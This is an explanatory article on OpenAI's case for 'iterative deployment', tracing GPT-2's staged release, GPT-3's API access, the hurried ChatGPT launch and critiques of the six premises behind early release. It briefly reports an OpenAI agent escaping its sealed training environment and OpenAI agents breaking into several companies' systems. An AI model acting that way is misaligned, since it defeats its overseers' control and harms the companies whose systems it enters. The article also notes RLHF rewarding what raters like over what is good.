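# OpenAI's Case for Releasing ChatGPT Early, and What Followed

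## What was ChatGPT, and how had OpenAI released its earlier models?

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released it free on the web on 30 November 2022 and said that day that its answers were sometimes wrong and sometimes harmful. The company described the release as a step in "iterative deployment", which means releasing a series of increasingly capable AI systems to the public and using the experience of each to make the next safer. OpenAI says this also gives society time to adapt. People have disagreed ever since about whether this justified giving an imperfect system to everybody, partly because OpenAI had released its earlier, weaker models much more slowly.

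### How a language model becomes a chatbot

A language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict which word comes next. Given the start of a passage, it picks a likely next word, adds it, and repeats. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the company's models this way to the US Senate in 2023. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and the parameter count is a rough measure of the model's size. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model among the most capable in existence at the time. GPT-2 arguably qualified in 2019, when it set records on several language tests, but it no longer does.

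A model that predicts web text well won't necessarily do what anyone asks of it. Type a question into GPT-3 and a likely continuation might be an answer, or it might be four more questions of the sort one finds on a quiz page. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described OpenAI's remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model towards answers that people rate highly. They began with GPT-3 and worked in three steps:

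1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which customers had typed into OpenAI's own service, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. GPT-3 answered a further set of about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3 so that the scores went up.

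OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred its answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on two standard tests of social bias. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) adds that making a model better at following instructions also makes it better at following bad ones.

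Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of academic language tasks, and the contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT to both of the resulting models. The academic tasks were a poor guide to what customers wanted. This is decent early evidence that developers learn things from real use that they don't learn in the laboratory, though the users in this case were customers of a restricted service.

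ChatGPT applied the same method to conversation. According to OpenAI (2022), the company started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year, and had trainers write dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant. The launch announcement compared how InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered a question about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then answered as if the premise were true. This was a real improvement, but mostly the dialogue format and the audience were new. The technique was nearly the same as before, and developers could already pay for a closely related GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had announced two days earlier.

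### GPT-2: release by stages

In February 2019, OpenAI had to decide for the first time how to release a language model it worried people would misuse. It announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but declined to publish the full version, fearing that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (first reported as 117 million). It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported that day.

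In May OpenAI began to call this "staged release", meaning that it published a model in steps, by size or by group of users, and checked for harm between steps. Solaiman and colleagues explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

OpenAI and its outside partners used the time to study how GPT-2 could be misused. In a Cornell University study that OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In a later survey, the medium model scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the next size up 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. A centre on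 extremism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on the writings of four ideologies, including jihadism and white supremacy, and got usable propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, short of the 99.9% or higher accuracy that the company had said in August was needed in practice.

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no actual cases.

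It's hard to know what to make of that. Perhaps the fears were excessive, as many academics argued at the time, some of whom suspected a publicity stunt. Perhaps the model wasn't good enough to be worth a spammer's effort, which is roughly what OpenAI thought. Or perhaps misuse went unnoticed, because anyone who downloads a model can run it in private, and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. The delay also didn't keep the technology scarce. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger models before November. A staged release can also fail outright. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developer first offered access only through a hosted service, but the model itself leaked 12 days later.

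### GPT-3 and Codex: release behind an interface

OpenAI released GPT-3 differently from its earlier models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) had warned that GPT-3's writing was harder to tell from a human's than that of smaller models, which made it more useful for both good and bad purposes. OpenAI did not publish the model for download at any size. From June 2020, it kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let approved customers send text to it and receive text back through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program uses another. This was a restricted release, which gives only selected users or organisations access to a model.

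OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering its models through an API instead of publishing them: selling access would pay for research, the models were too large and expensive for most people to run, and the company could cut off a customer who misused the API but could never recall a published model. OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live, asking who the users were and how open-ended the product was. It considered open-ended products, in which anyone could generate large amounts of text from any prompt, "especially susceptible to misuse". ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched two and a half years later, fits that description.

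OpenAI loosened its restrictions gradually. By March 2021 more than 300 applications were running on GPT-3 and producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). In August OpenAI (2021) offered Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that turns plain English into computer code, to a limited group through the same interface, and promised to expand access "as quickly as we can safely". On 18 November, 17 months after GPT-3's first customers gained access, OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list, crediting better safeguards such as a content filter and the Instruct models.

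OpenAI's fullest account of what it had learned in that time is *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which Miles Brundage, a policy researcher there, and seven colleagues published that March. The main lesson was that OpenAI had prepared for the wrong kinds of misuse. It had focused its rules and detection systems on political disinformation and malicious code. The hundreds of people it found and stopped were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spamming for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

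OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's output to make it harder to write long fake articles. It then ran a pilot study and found that the caps had little effect on violations of its policies. Staff came to suspect that short posts promoting existing misleading content were a greater danger, which they probably would have struggled to discover by reasoning alone.

Still, outsiders had to take much of this on trust, since OpenAI published no count of incidents by type. OpenAI also listed "starting with a small user base" among its methods, and noted that both GPT-3 and InstructGPT had begun as private trials. The experience of 2020 to 2022 is therefore good evidence for learning from deployment, but much weaker evidence for deploying to everyone at once.

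### The launch of ChatGPT

Nearly nine months after that post, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public with no waiting list. The company called it a "research preview" and said it wanted to get users' feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. VentureBeat (2022) reported that day that Altman had called it an early demo and "very much a research release".

In the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had several faults. It sometimes gave plausible but wrong or nonsensical answers, and it could fail a question but answer it correctly after a slight rewording. It was wordy, partly because the trainers had preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. This was a small early example of RLHF rewarding what raters like over what is good. ChatGPT also guessed what ambiguous requests meant when it should have asked. It would sometimes follow harmful instructions or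 show bias, despite a filter that OpenAI expected to miss some unsafe content and block some safe content.

OpenAI also explained why the false answers were hard to fix. The reinforcement learning stage had no source of truth to check against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. The human trainers who wrote example answers knew different things from the model, so imitating them could teach it to assert things it did not know. The company invited users to report bad outputs, particularly those that might turn up in ordinary use, and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. Reports came quickly. On the first day, one user asked for a nonfiction-style story about the health benefits of eating crushed glass and got a harmful reply.

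OpenAI's "preview" soon had an enormous audience. *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), an anniversary article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, collects the early counts and the company's later disclosures. CTV News supplies the figure for February 2026. The latest figure, 1.2 billion weekly users, comes from *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ on OpenAI's 29 September announcement.

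| Date | Users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 5 days after launch | 1 million in total |
| 2 months after launch | 100 million a month (an estimate) |
| November 2023 | 100 million a week |
| August 2024 | 200 million a week |
| End of 2024 | 300 million a week |
| February 2025 | 400 million a week |
| October 2025 | 800 million a week |
| February 2026 | 900 million a week |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion a week |

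The first row counts everyone who had signed up. The second is an estimate by the bank UBS of how many people used the service in January 2023. The rest count weekly users, which is why 100 million appears twice. The weekly figures all come from OpenAI. Adam Fry, an OpenAI product lead, repeated the 1.2 billion figure on 2 November 2026, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

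### The quarrel over what GPT-2 had meant

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or beats people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the company could only practice for the jump by treating current systems "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it said it had done with GPT-2. OpenAI now expected continuous progress, and it adopted iterative deployment because it believed that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

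Brundage, who had by then left the company, objected publicly. He praised most of the post but said the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, according to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and he said none of that rested on a belief in sudden progress. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

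Brundage was defending his own work, since he co-wrote both the original announcement and the May update, but the documents from 2019 mostly support his account. In May of that year, OpenAI said staged release was meant to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications for society and evaluate the effects of each stage, which is very close to what it would later say about ChatGPT. Its list of factors in the decision included how easily people could use each size of model, how soon others would replicate it and what misuse had appeared, but not a sudden leap to AGI.

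OpenAI's version also has some merit. The company treated GPT-2 partly as a rehearsal, and in November 2019 it called the process a "test case" for the developers of future powerful models. Brundage's "100%" is a bit strong, because in February OpenAI had said only that it was withholding the full model and would discuss the matter again in six months. MIT Technology Review described the staged release in May as a revision of that position. But a company can rehearse for models that get steadily more powerful without believing in sudden jumps in capability.

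The two accounts of GPT-2's staged release have different implications for future releases. If it was an early case of iterative deployment, then iterative deployment includes holding a model back while people look for harm, and ChatGPT's launch was a looser form of it. But OpenAI has little reason to be that cautious now if the staged release was a mistake based on a bad theory. Brundage thought the 2025 post set a burden of proof under which OpenAI would "just keep shipping" unless someone produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and he called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

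## What is the argument for releasing imperfect systems early?

OpenAI makes two arguments for iterative deployment, often in the same sentence. The learning argument is that real use shows developers faults and misuse that testing misses, so each release helps make the next one safer. The adaptation argument is that early release gives people and institutions time to prepare for stronger systems. The alternative is to make a powerful system safe before anybody uses it, but OpenAI argues that nobody can know in advance everything that needs fixing. Achiam (2023), a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that in 2019 he favored making systems safe first, wanted the company to stick to pure scientific research, and opposed selling AI at all.

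### How OpenAI has put it

On the day it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI argued only that it learns from each release, and didn't mention society's need to prepare. In a two-sentence passage headed "Iterative deployment", it wrote that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex had informed ChatGPT's safeguards. It ended the announcement by promising to apply what it learned from ChatGPT to more capable systems.

But OpenAI had used a version of the adaptation argument for GPT-2, and Altman was soon using it for ChatGPT. In an early 2023 interview, transcribed in *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he said the responsible course was to release the technology very gradually, so that people, institutions and policymakers could get a feel for it, rather than to drop a very powerful AGI on the world all at once.

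OpenAI made its fullest statement of the argument that February, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It said that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong so far, which made it very difficult to plan without real-world experience. Deploying weaker versions would reduce the number of "one shot to get it right" situations. A gradual transition would also give people time to understand what was happening, adjust the economy and put regulation in place, and would let them work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low".

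OpenAI made the learning argument most plainly in *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023): "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The company said it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. It added that first-hand experience had drawn people into the debate about AI more effectively than second-hand accounts could have. Nearly two years later, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually, give society time to adapt, and learn from experience.

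In March 2025, in the post that reinterpreted GPT-2, OpenAI called the launch of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test", meaning that people's reactions depended on how they expected AI to advance. According to OpenAI, people who expected a sudden jump thought the launch was bad for safety, while those who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn.

This diagnosis conveniently reduces the whole dispute to one question about the shape of progress. Someone who expects perfectly smooth progress could still object to the launch because users might get hurt, governments might waste the time it gives them, or the release might speed up AI development. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* pointed out that learning from systems already in use also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. That overlap is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument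 wrong.

Altman has since grown more confident. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he called iterative deployment one of the company's best decisions and said it had become the industry standard. He justified it there entirely as a way to help people adapt, since they could form intuitions about AI while society and the technology evolved together. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that society has to contend with "each successive level of AI capability", and that this takes time. He also credited the GPT-2 episode with leading OpenAI to the strategy, which is closer to Brundage's history than to the one OpenAI had published a year earlier.

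By November 2026 he was back to learning. OpenAI's AI agents had by then broken into the systems of several companies, and Altman told the DealBook Summit that these incidents were lessons and that confronting reality was the only known way to make the technology safe. (The account is 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report of a *New York Times* story.)

### Learning without adaptation

OpenAI sometimes argues that early release helps it learn and sometimes that it helps society prepare, but the first can happen without the second. Suppose users find a hundred faults in a chatbot and OpenAI fixes each within two weeks, while schools, courts and ministries carry on as before. OpenAI would have learned a great deal, but nobody else would have prepared for anything. This is plausible because a company that runs its model on its own computers can change it in days, while a legislature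 can easily take years to pass a law.

Learning from early releases may even leave people less time to adapt. In its 2022 review of how people had misused GPT-3, OpenAI reported that developers overwhelmingly preferred the InstructGPT models, which it had originally built for long-term safety research. A model that does what people ask is both safer and easier to sell. So when a company uses the lessons from a release to improve its product, more people buy it, and the company can afford to build the next one sooner.

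OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has more or less conceded that society is adapting too slowly to AI. In September 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch, he wrote that he was concerned "no one is prepared" for the consequences if AI kept advancing, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026). His concern is awkward for the argument that early release helps society adapt, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI learned anything from releasing early.

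The two arguments also support different kinds of release. A company needs varied users and good reporting to find faults, and a large trial might well be enough for that. Institutions can adapt only if the technology is common enough that a head teacher or a minister runs into it. ChatGPT's launch to everyone at once therefore makes more sense as a way to get society's attention than as an experiment, even though the experiment was the only reason OpenAI gave that day.

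### The six premises

OpenAI has never set its argument out step by step. But its texts commit it to six claims, and iterative deployment justifies a release like ChatGPT's only if all of them are at least roughly true:

1. Capability rises in steps small enough for lessons to carry over from one system to the next.
2. Real use shows faults that testing misses.
3. Harm from early faults is limited and reversible.
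4. Society uses the time to prepare.
5. Release does not bring dangerous systems forward by more than the preparation it buys.
6. The developer changes course when the balance shifts.

OpenAI states premise 1 openly. It said in a March 2025 post that if progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If capability jumps instead, the lessons come from systems too different from the new one to be much help. For example, a company that has spent years teaching a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests may know little about controlling a system that makes its own plans.

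OpenAI's argument is more hedged than its slogans. In the same post, it called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it expected the transition to go "pretty quickly in the final stages", once AI could accelerate its own progress. If that's right, lessons from earlier models will be least reliable when they matter most. One remedy is to release models in smaller steps. In STVP's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), a talk at Stanford, OpenAI's speaker said more capable models would call for even more iterative releases and a tighter feedback loop, but that it wasn't yet obvious how to do this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thinks AI has already gone through several discontinuities and that more are coming.

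Premise 2 is better supported, given how badly OpenAI misjudged what people would do with GPT-3. If it were false, a public release would expose people to a faulty product and teach the company nothing that hired testers couldn't. But developers can learn in other ways too. Altman showed a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond* to Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous. The draft had a line about learning as much as possible from deployments. Soares replied that a developer can also learn by studying how its existing systems work inside, as he recounts in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. The published version of the line no longer mentions learning.

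Premise 3 is mostly an assumption, made in the phrase about relatively low stakes. That phrase conflates the stakes for civilisation with the stakes for individual users. ChatGPT in 2022 was not going to end civilisation, but the stakes could be very high for someone who acted on a bad answer, and retraining the model would not undo an injury. Even a rare fault also affects many people when hundreds of millions use the product.

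OpenAI used to limit early harm by restricting the number of users, as it did with GPT-3. As late as April 2023 it said it released new systems to "a steadily broadening group of people", which is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's launch. If early harm is serious or permanent, the company may still learn from it, but users bear the harm, and OpenAI would need a further argument to justify that.

Premise 4 is outside OpenAI's control, because a company can give others time to prepare but can't make them use it. Altman was aware of this in February 2023, when he tweeted that current tools weren't very scary but that potentially scary ones might not be far off, and that institutions would need enough time, as Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI's texts suggest that people who have used an early system will understand what is coming and act. That's plausible, but a public that has spent years with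 a likeable and rather unreliable chatbot may instead conclude that there is little to prepare for.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes two schools of thought. One treats AI as a "normal technology", like the printing press or the internet, which gives society a chance to adapt using the usual tools of public policy. The other concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. OpenAI puts systems of roughly today's capability in the normal category. This supports premise 4 for chatbots but leaves the case open for stronger systems, which are the ones society is meant to be preparing for. If nobody prepares, earlier releases won't make later ones less surprising.

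OpenAI defends premise 5 the least in its texts, though it may be the most important of the six. Suppose a release gives the world two extra years of useful experience, but the money and rivalry it sets off bring dangerous systems three years closer. The world is then a year worse off. OpenAI knew about this danger, and in *Our approach to AI safety* it called for effective governance at a global level "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". But it didn't explain why its own releases wouldn't tempt others to cut corners. It is optimistic mainly because it believes an early start makes for a gentler transition, a claim that Scott Alexander's objection, below, challenges.

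### When would OpenAI change course?

Premise 6 is a safeguard in case the other premises start to fail. If the developer notices and stops, the damage is limited. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that "the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployments" could shift at some point, listing downsides such as "empowering malicious actors, creating social and economic disruptions, and accelerating an unsafe race". OpenAI said that if this happened, it "would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment".

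OpenAI thus named an unsafe race as a possible result of its own strategy, but it didn't say how much faster rivals would have to move, what would make the race unsafe, or who would decide. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI has met its condition, and people inside the company have strong reasons to believe that it hasn't. Soares told Altman that the draft sentence was too vague for him to fully understand, and asked for more detail. The published sentence adds only three words to the draft, "around continuous deployment", which if anything narrow the promise.

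OpenAI has been more precise elsewhere. In its 2018 Charter, it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did, and gave as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Scott Alexander praised this clause in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, but asked who would judge the odds and which projects would count. Even so, the condition is specific enough for people to debate whether it has been met.

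OpenAI did later set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties a model's capabilities to the safeguards it must have. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels: "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It doesn't track competition between developers, so competition can't trigger a threshold, however intense it gets.

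In March 2025 OpenAI said that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might change course by testing the model in secure settings, limiting it to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. These are forms of restricted release, much like GPT-3's. In *Our principles*, Altman went further, saying he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before proceeding.

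OpenAI has stopped at least once. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models that September, after an agent escaped from the sealed environment where OpenAI was training it. This gives premise 6 some support. But an accident inside the company prompted the pause, and OpenAI said it came "at a real competitive cost". Stopping puts a company at a greater disadvantage when a race is intense, which is a problem for a safeguard that is supposed to respond to races.

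### Does gradual release justify fast research?

Alexander's objection would stand even if progress were perfectly smooth. He pointed out that if OpenAI wanted society to adjust gradually, it would release one system, wait until society had fully adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could from it, and only then release the next. Instead, it launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 a few months later. Nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these. In his view, the strategy was gradual only in that OpenAI wasn't doing all its research in secret and then releasing the results at once.

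Alexander thought moving fast was harmful even if the chatbots themselves were harmless, because the research behind them brings dangerous systems closer and leaves less time for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He called this burning timeline. Over the previous year, forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which would leave researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, and the change in their estimate doesn't show what caused it, but his objection doesn't depend on those dates.

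This objection seems right against the argument as OpenAI published it. The reasons *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives for adjusting incrementally support taking small steps, but not taking them quickly, and some of them favour waiting. The objection is weaker against the launch of ChatGPT alone. The underlying model already existed, so keeping the chatbot private would have hidden that research without slowing it. The launch shortened the timeline only if it sped up later research, which brings the question back to premise 5.

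Alexander also guessed at three replies OpenAI might make. The first is that careful developers should hurry now to build a lead, then use it to slow down later, when the systems are dangerous and safety research on them is most valuable. The second is that they should find the easy improvements in algorithms now, so that later progress depends on bigger computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. The third is that faster progress now might lead a fairly weak system to do something frightening while the world still has time to respond.

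He doubted all of these. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had matched OpenAI's language models within months, so there was little sign that OpenAI had a lead to use. The alignment researchers he talked to already had plenty of work to do on existing models. The biggest problem is that the plan requires companies that raced in the early years to behave responsibly later, when they could make far more money by continuing to race.

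The best answer to Alexander builds on the point about computers. Altman had outlined it in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where he wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". A timeline is the time until AGI arrives, and takeoff is the progress from AGI to much more powerful systems. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, written by two people outside OpenAI, explains the reasoning more fully, though neither of them was fully convinced by it.

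The argument starts from the claim that a slow takeoff is safer, because people can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and governments have time to react. A slow takeoff is also more likely if AGI comes soon. At the time of writing there were only a handful of leading developers, all Western and most of them worried about the risks, so they had a better chance of agreeing to slow down together than a larger and more varied group would have later. There was also less overhang, meaning unused computing power or unreleased capability that could later cause a sudden jump. If developers stopped training large models for ten years while chips kept improving, the first company to resume could build a system far more capable than any before it. Finally, a month spent with very powerful systems is more useful than a month spent waiting for them, since researchers can experiment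 on them directly and regulators tend to respond to things that exist.

If all that is right, wanting a gradual transition can be a reason to hurry. Suppose moving fast loses *a* months now but gains *b* months during takeoff, and a month during takeoff is *r* times as valuable as a month now. Then hurrying is better if *r* × *b* is greater than *a*. One reader who commented on the post guessed that a pause would gain six months now but lose three months later. By that estimate, hurrying is better if the later months are more than twice as valuable. Another reader thought they were ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would make hurrying clearly better.

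These are guesses, though, and the answer depends heavily on *b*. If takeoff will be fast whatever companies do, then *b* is about zero and hurrying only loses time. A third reader complained that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and that nobody can simply choose a slow one.

The part of the argument that applies most directly to ChatGPT needs fewer assumptions. If OpenAI had held the chatbot back, another company might have released something similar later, and the public would then have encountered a more capable system with no warning. This supports releasing existing models, but not building the next one quickly. The case for building quickly still depends on computing power growing slowly enough to stretch out the later stages, and OpenAI has been working to make it grow faster. In *Our principles*, Altman wrote that the company was "buying huge amounts of compute while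 our revenue is relatively small" and pushing to build data centres around the world.

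## Why did OpenAI launch ChatGPT when it did?

The argument for early release leaves open which system to release and when. In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI had a working chatbot that it had decided not to launch, and it was preparing a stronger model, GPT-4. In mid-November it changed its mind, and it released ChatGPT on the web about two weeks later. OpenAI now treats the launch as a model case of iterative deployment, which raises the question of how much that idea influenced the decision.

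### From a shelved chatbot to a two-week sprint

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a project from December 2021 that searched the web and wrote answers, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), which draws on interviews with four people who worked on the chatbot. The team liked WebGPT's conversational format and gave GPT-3.5 a similar one. Product work began in the summer of 2022. Evan Morikawa, an engineering manager, told Gergely (2023) in *Inside OpenAI* that a few engineers, designers and researchers took over a room with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and started trying out ideas. They had their own code and computers, and management wanted them to work like a young start-up looking for something people would use. OpenAI called the launch a "research preview", which somewhat understates this effort to find a product.

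OpenAI's staff weren't impressed with the chatbot they had built. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes, in an interview that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes. OpenAI had already shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference that year and got almost no reaction. The team gave the prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, and the researcher Liam Fedus recalls that roughly 10% of them, or about five people, used it every day. Two of the testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later took this as a sign that people would keep using it, but so few daily users can't have seemed impressive at the time.

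The team also disagreed about what to build. Some wanted a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, while John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, wanted to keep the chatbot general. According to Forbes, Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on specialised tools, but these failed to catch on inside the company. Meanwhile, Stable Diffusion and similar tools had set off a burst of activity across the industry, and in November OpenAI returned to the chatbot. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Roose (2023) reports that staff were told in the middle of that month to release a chatbot quickly. An executive announced that it would be free and would be called "Chat with GPT-3.5".

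People inside OpenAI had sensible reasons to wait. GPT-4 would make a better chatbot, and some staff wanted something more polished, especially as Facebook had just withdrawn Galactica, a bot that had produced false research. Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim told The Verge that Schulman cast the deciding vote. Schulman and Altman thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly, and Schulman chose November 30.

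Most of the system already existed, but its security weaknesses were untested, so the team cancelled Thanksgiving and spent much of the two weeks on red teaming, or attacking a system to find out how it fails. Two weeks was very short compared with the nine months OpenAI had taken to publish all of GPT-2 and the 17 months it had taken to drop the waiting list for GPT-3. However, OpenAI already had more than two years' experience of how customers used related models.

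### The rumour about Anthropic

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a Reuters story from June 2026, gives the most specific explanation for the timing. In late 2022, OpenAI heard that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, according to four people familiar with the matter, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later.

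These sources are anonymous and spoke more than three years after the launch, when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. These weaknesses matter less because other reporting supports their account. By February 2023, Roose had reported that OpenAI feared being upstaged by rivals. The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* also reports that Altman pushed for the launch to beat competitors and observe real use, despite staff concerns about readiness.

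The accounts agree fairly well about the date but less well about who decided and why. Kim and Fedus stress Schulman's conviction, Reuters' sources stress Altman's order, and Forbes doesn't mention Anthropic. These accounts can all be true. Schulman and Altman may have believed in early release for years, and the rumour may have led to a deadline. The failure of the specialised tools explains why OpenAI went back to the chatbot, but competition explains much better why it had to finish over a holiday.

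If so, the launch was a product of race dynamics, meaning competition that pushes developers to release sooner or test less than they would alone, and some of this pressure existed before ChatGPT. It is unclear how much longer OpenAI would have waited without the rumour, but the main alternative under discussion was to wait for GPT-4.

### Money, data and feedback

Revenue probably didn't drive the timing. ChatGPT was free, OpenAI didn't charge for a better version until February 2023, and its staff expected few users. A competitive motive would still be partly commercial, because staying ahead of Anthropic would be worth money eventually.

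OpenAI does seem to have wanted to learn from users. Nick Turley, now ChatGPT's head of product, remembers planning to ship it, take the holiday, and then find out "what people want out of an AI assistant". But that is mostly market research, while the learning argument is about discovering faults and misuse. A company can find out what customers want without making its product safer. OpenAI's contest for reporting faults suggests that it wanted to hear about those too.

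There isn't much difference between feedback and training data for a company that trains its models on human preferences, though the people who describe the decision to launch talk about feedback rather than data. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT largely on prompts that customers typed, and a free chatbot would attract many more.

### How many users OpenAI expected

Some employees ran a betting pool on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a report in The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes. The Verge describes a Slack poll in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000, but someone suggested a million, which colleagues called wildly optimistic. Perhaps these were two different polls, or one employee forgot the outlier. Users in Japan crashed the servers within hours, while the researchers in San Francisco were asleep. ChatGPT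 passed a million users in five days, at least ten times the highest guess in the betting pool.

These forecasts are the best defence of the way OpenAI launched. If 50,000 users were expected, opening the site to everybody looks like a modest trial and not much of a break with the company's earlier caution. Turley says he would certainly not have shipped ChatGPT just before a holiday if he had known it would be a big deal.

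A forecast doesn't limit the number of users. If OpenAI wanted a trial with 50,000 people, it could have admitted that many and put the rest on a waiting list, as it had with GPT-3. It would have lost very little if the forecast was right, and kept control of the trial's size if it was wrong. But a company worried about Anthropic had an obvious reason not to limit access.

### What the board and the safety staff knew

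A nonprofit's board governed OpenAI and could dismiss Altman, as it briefly did in November 2023. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, was one of the directors who voted to remove him. In May 2024 she said on a podcast that the board had no advance notice of the launch: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, did not deny this in his reply. He said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues" and pointed to an independent review of the firing (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

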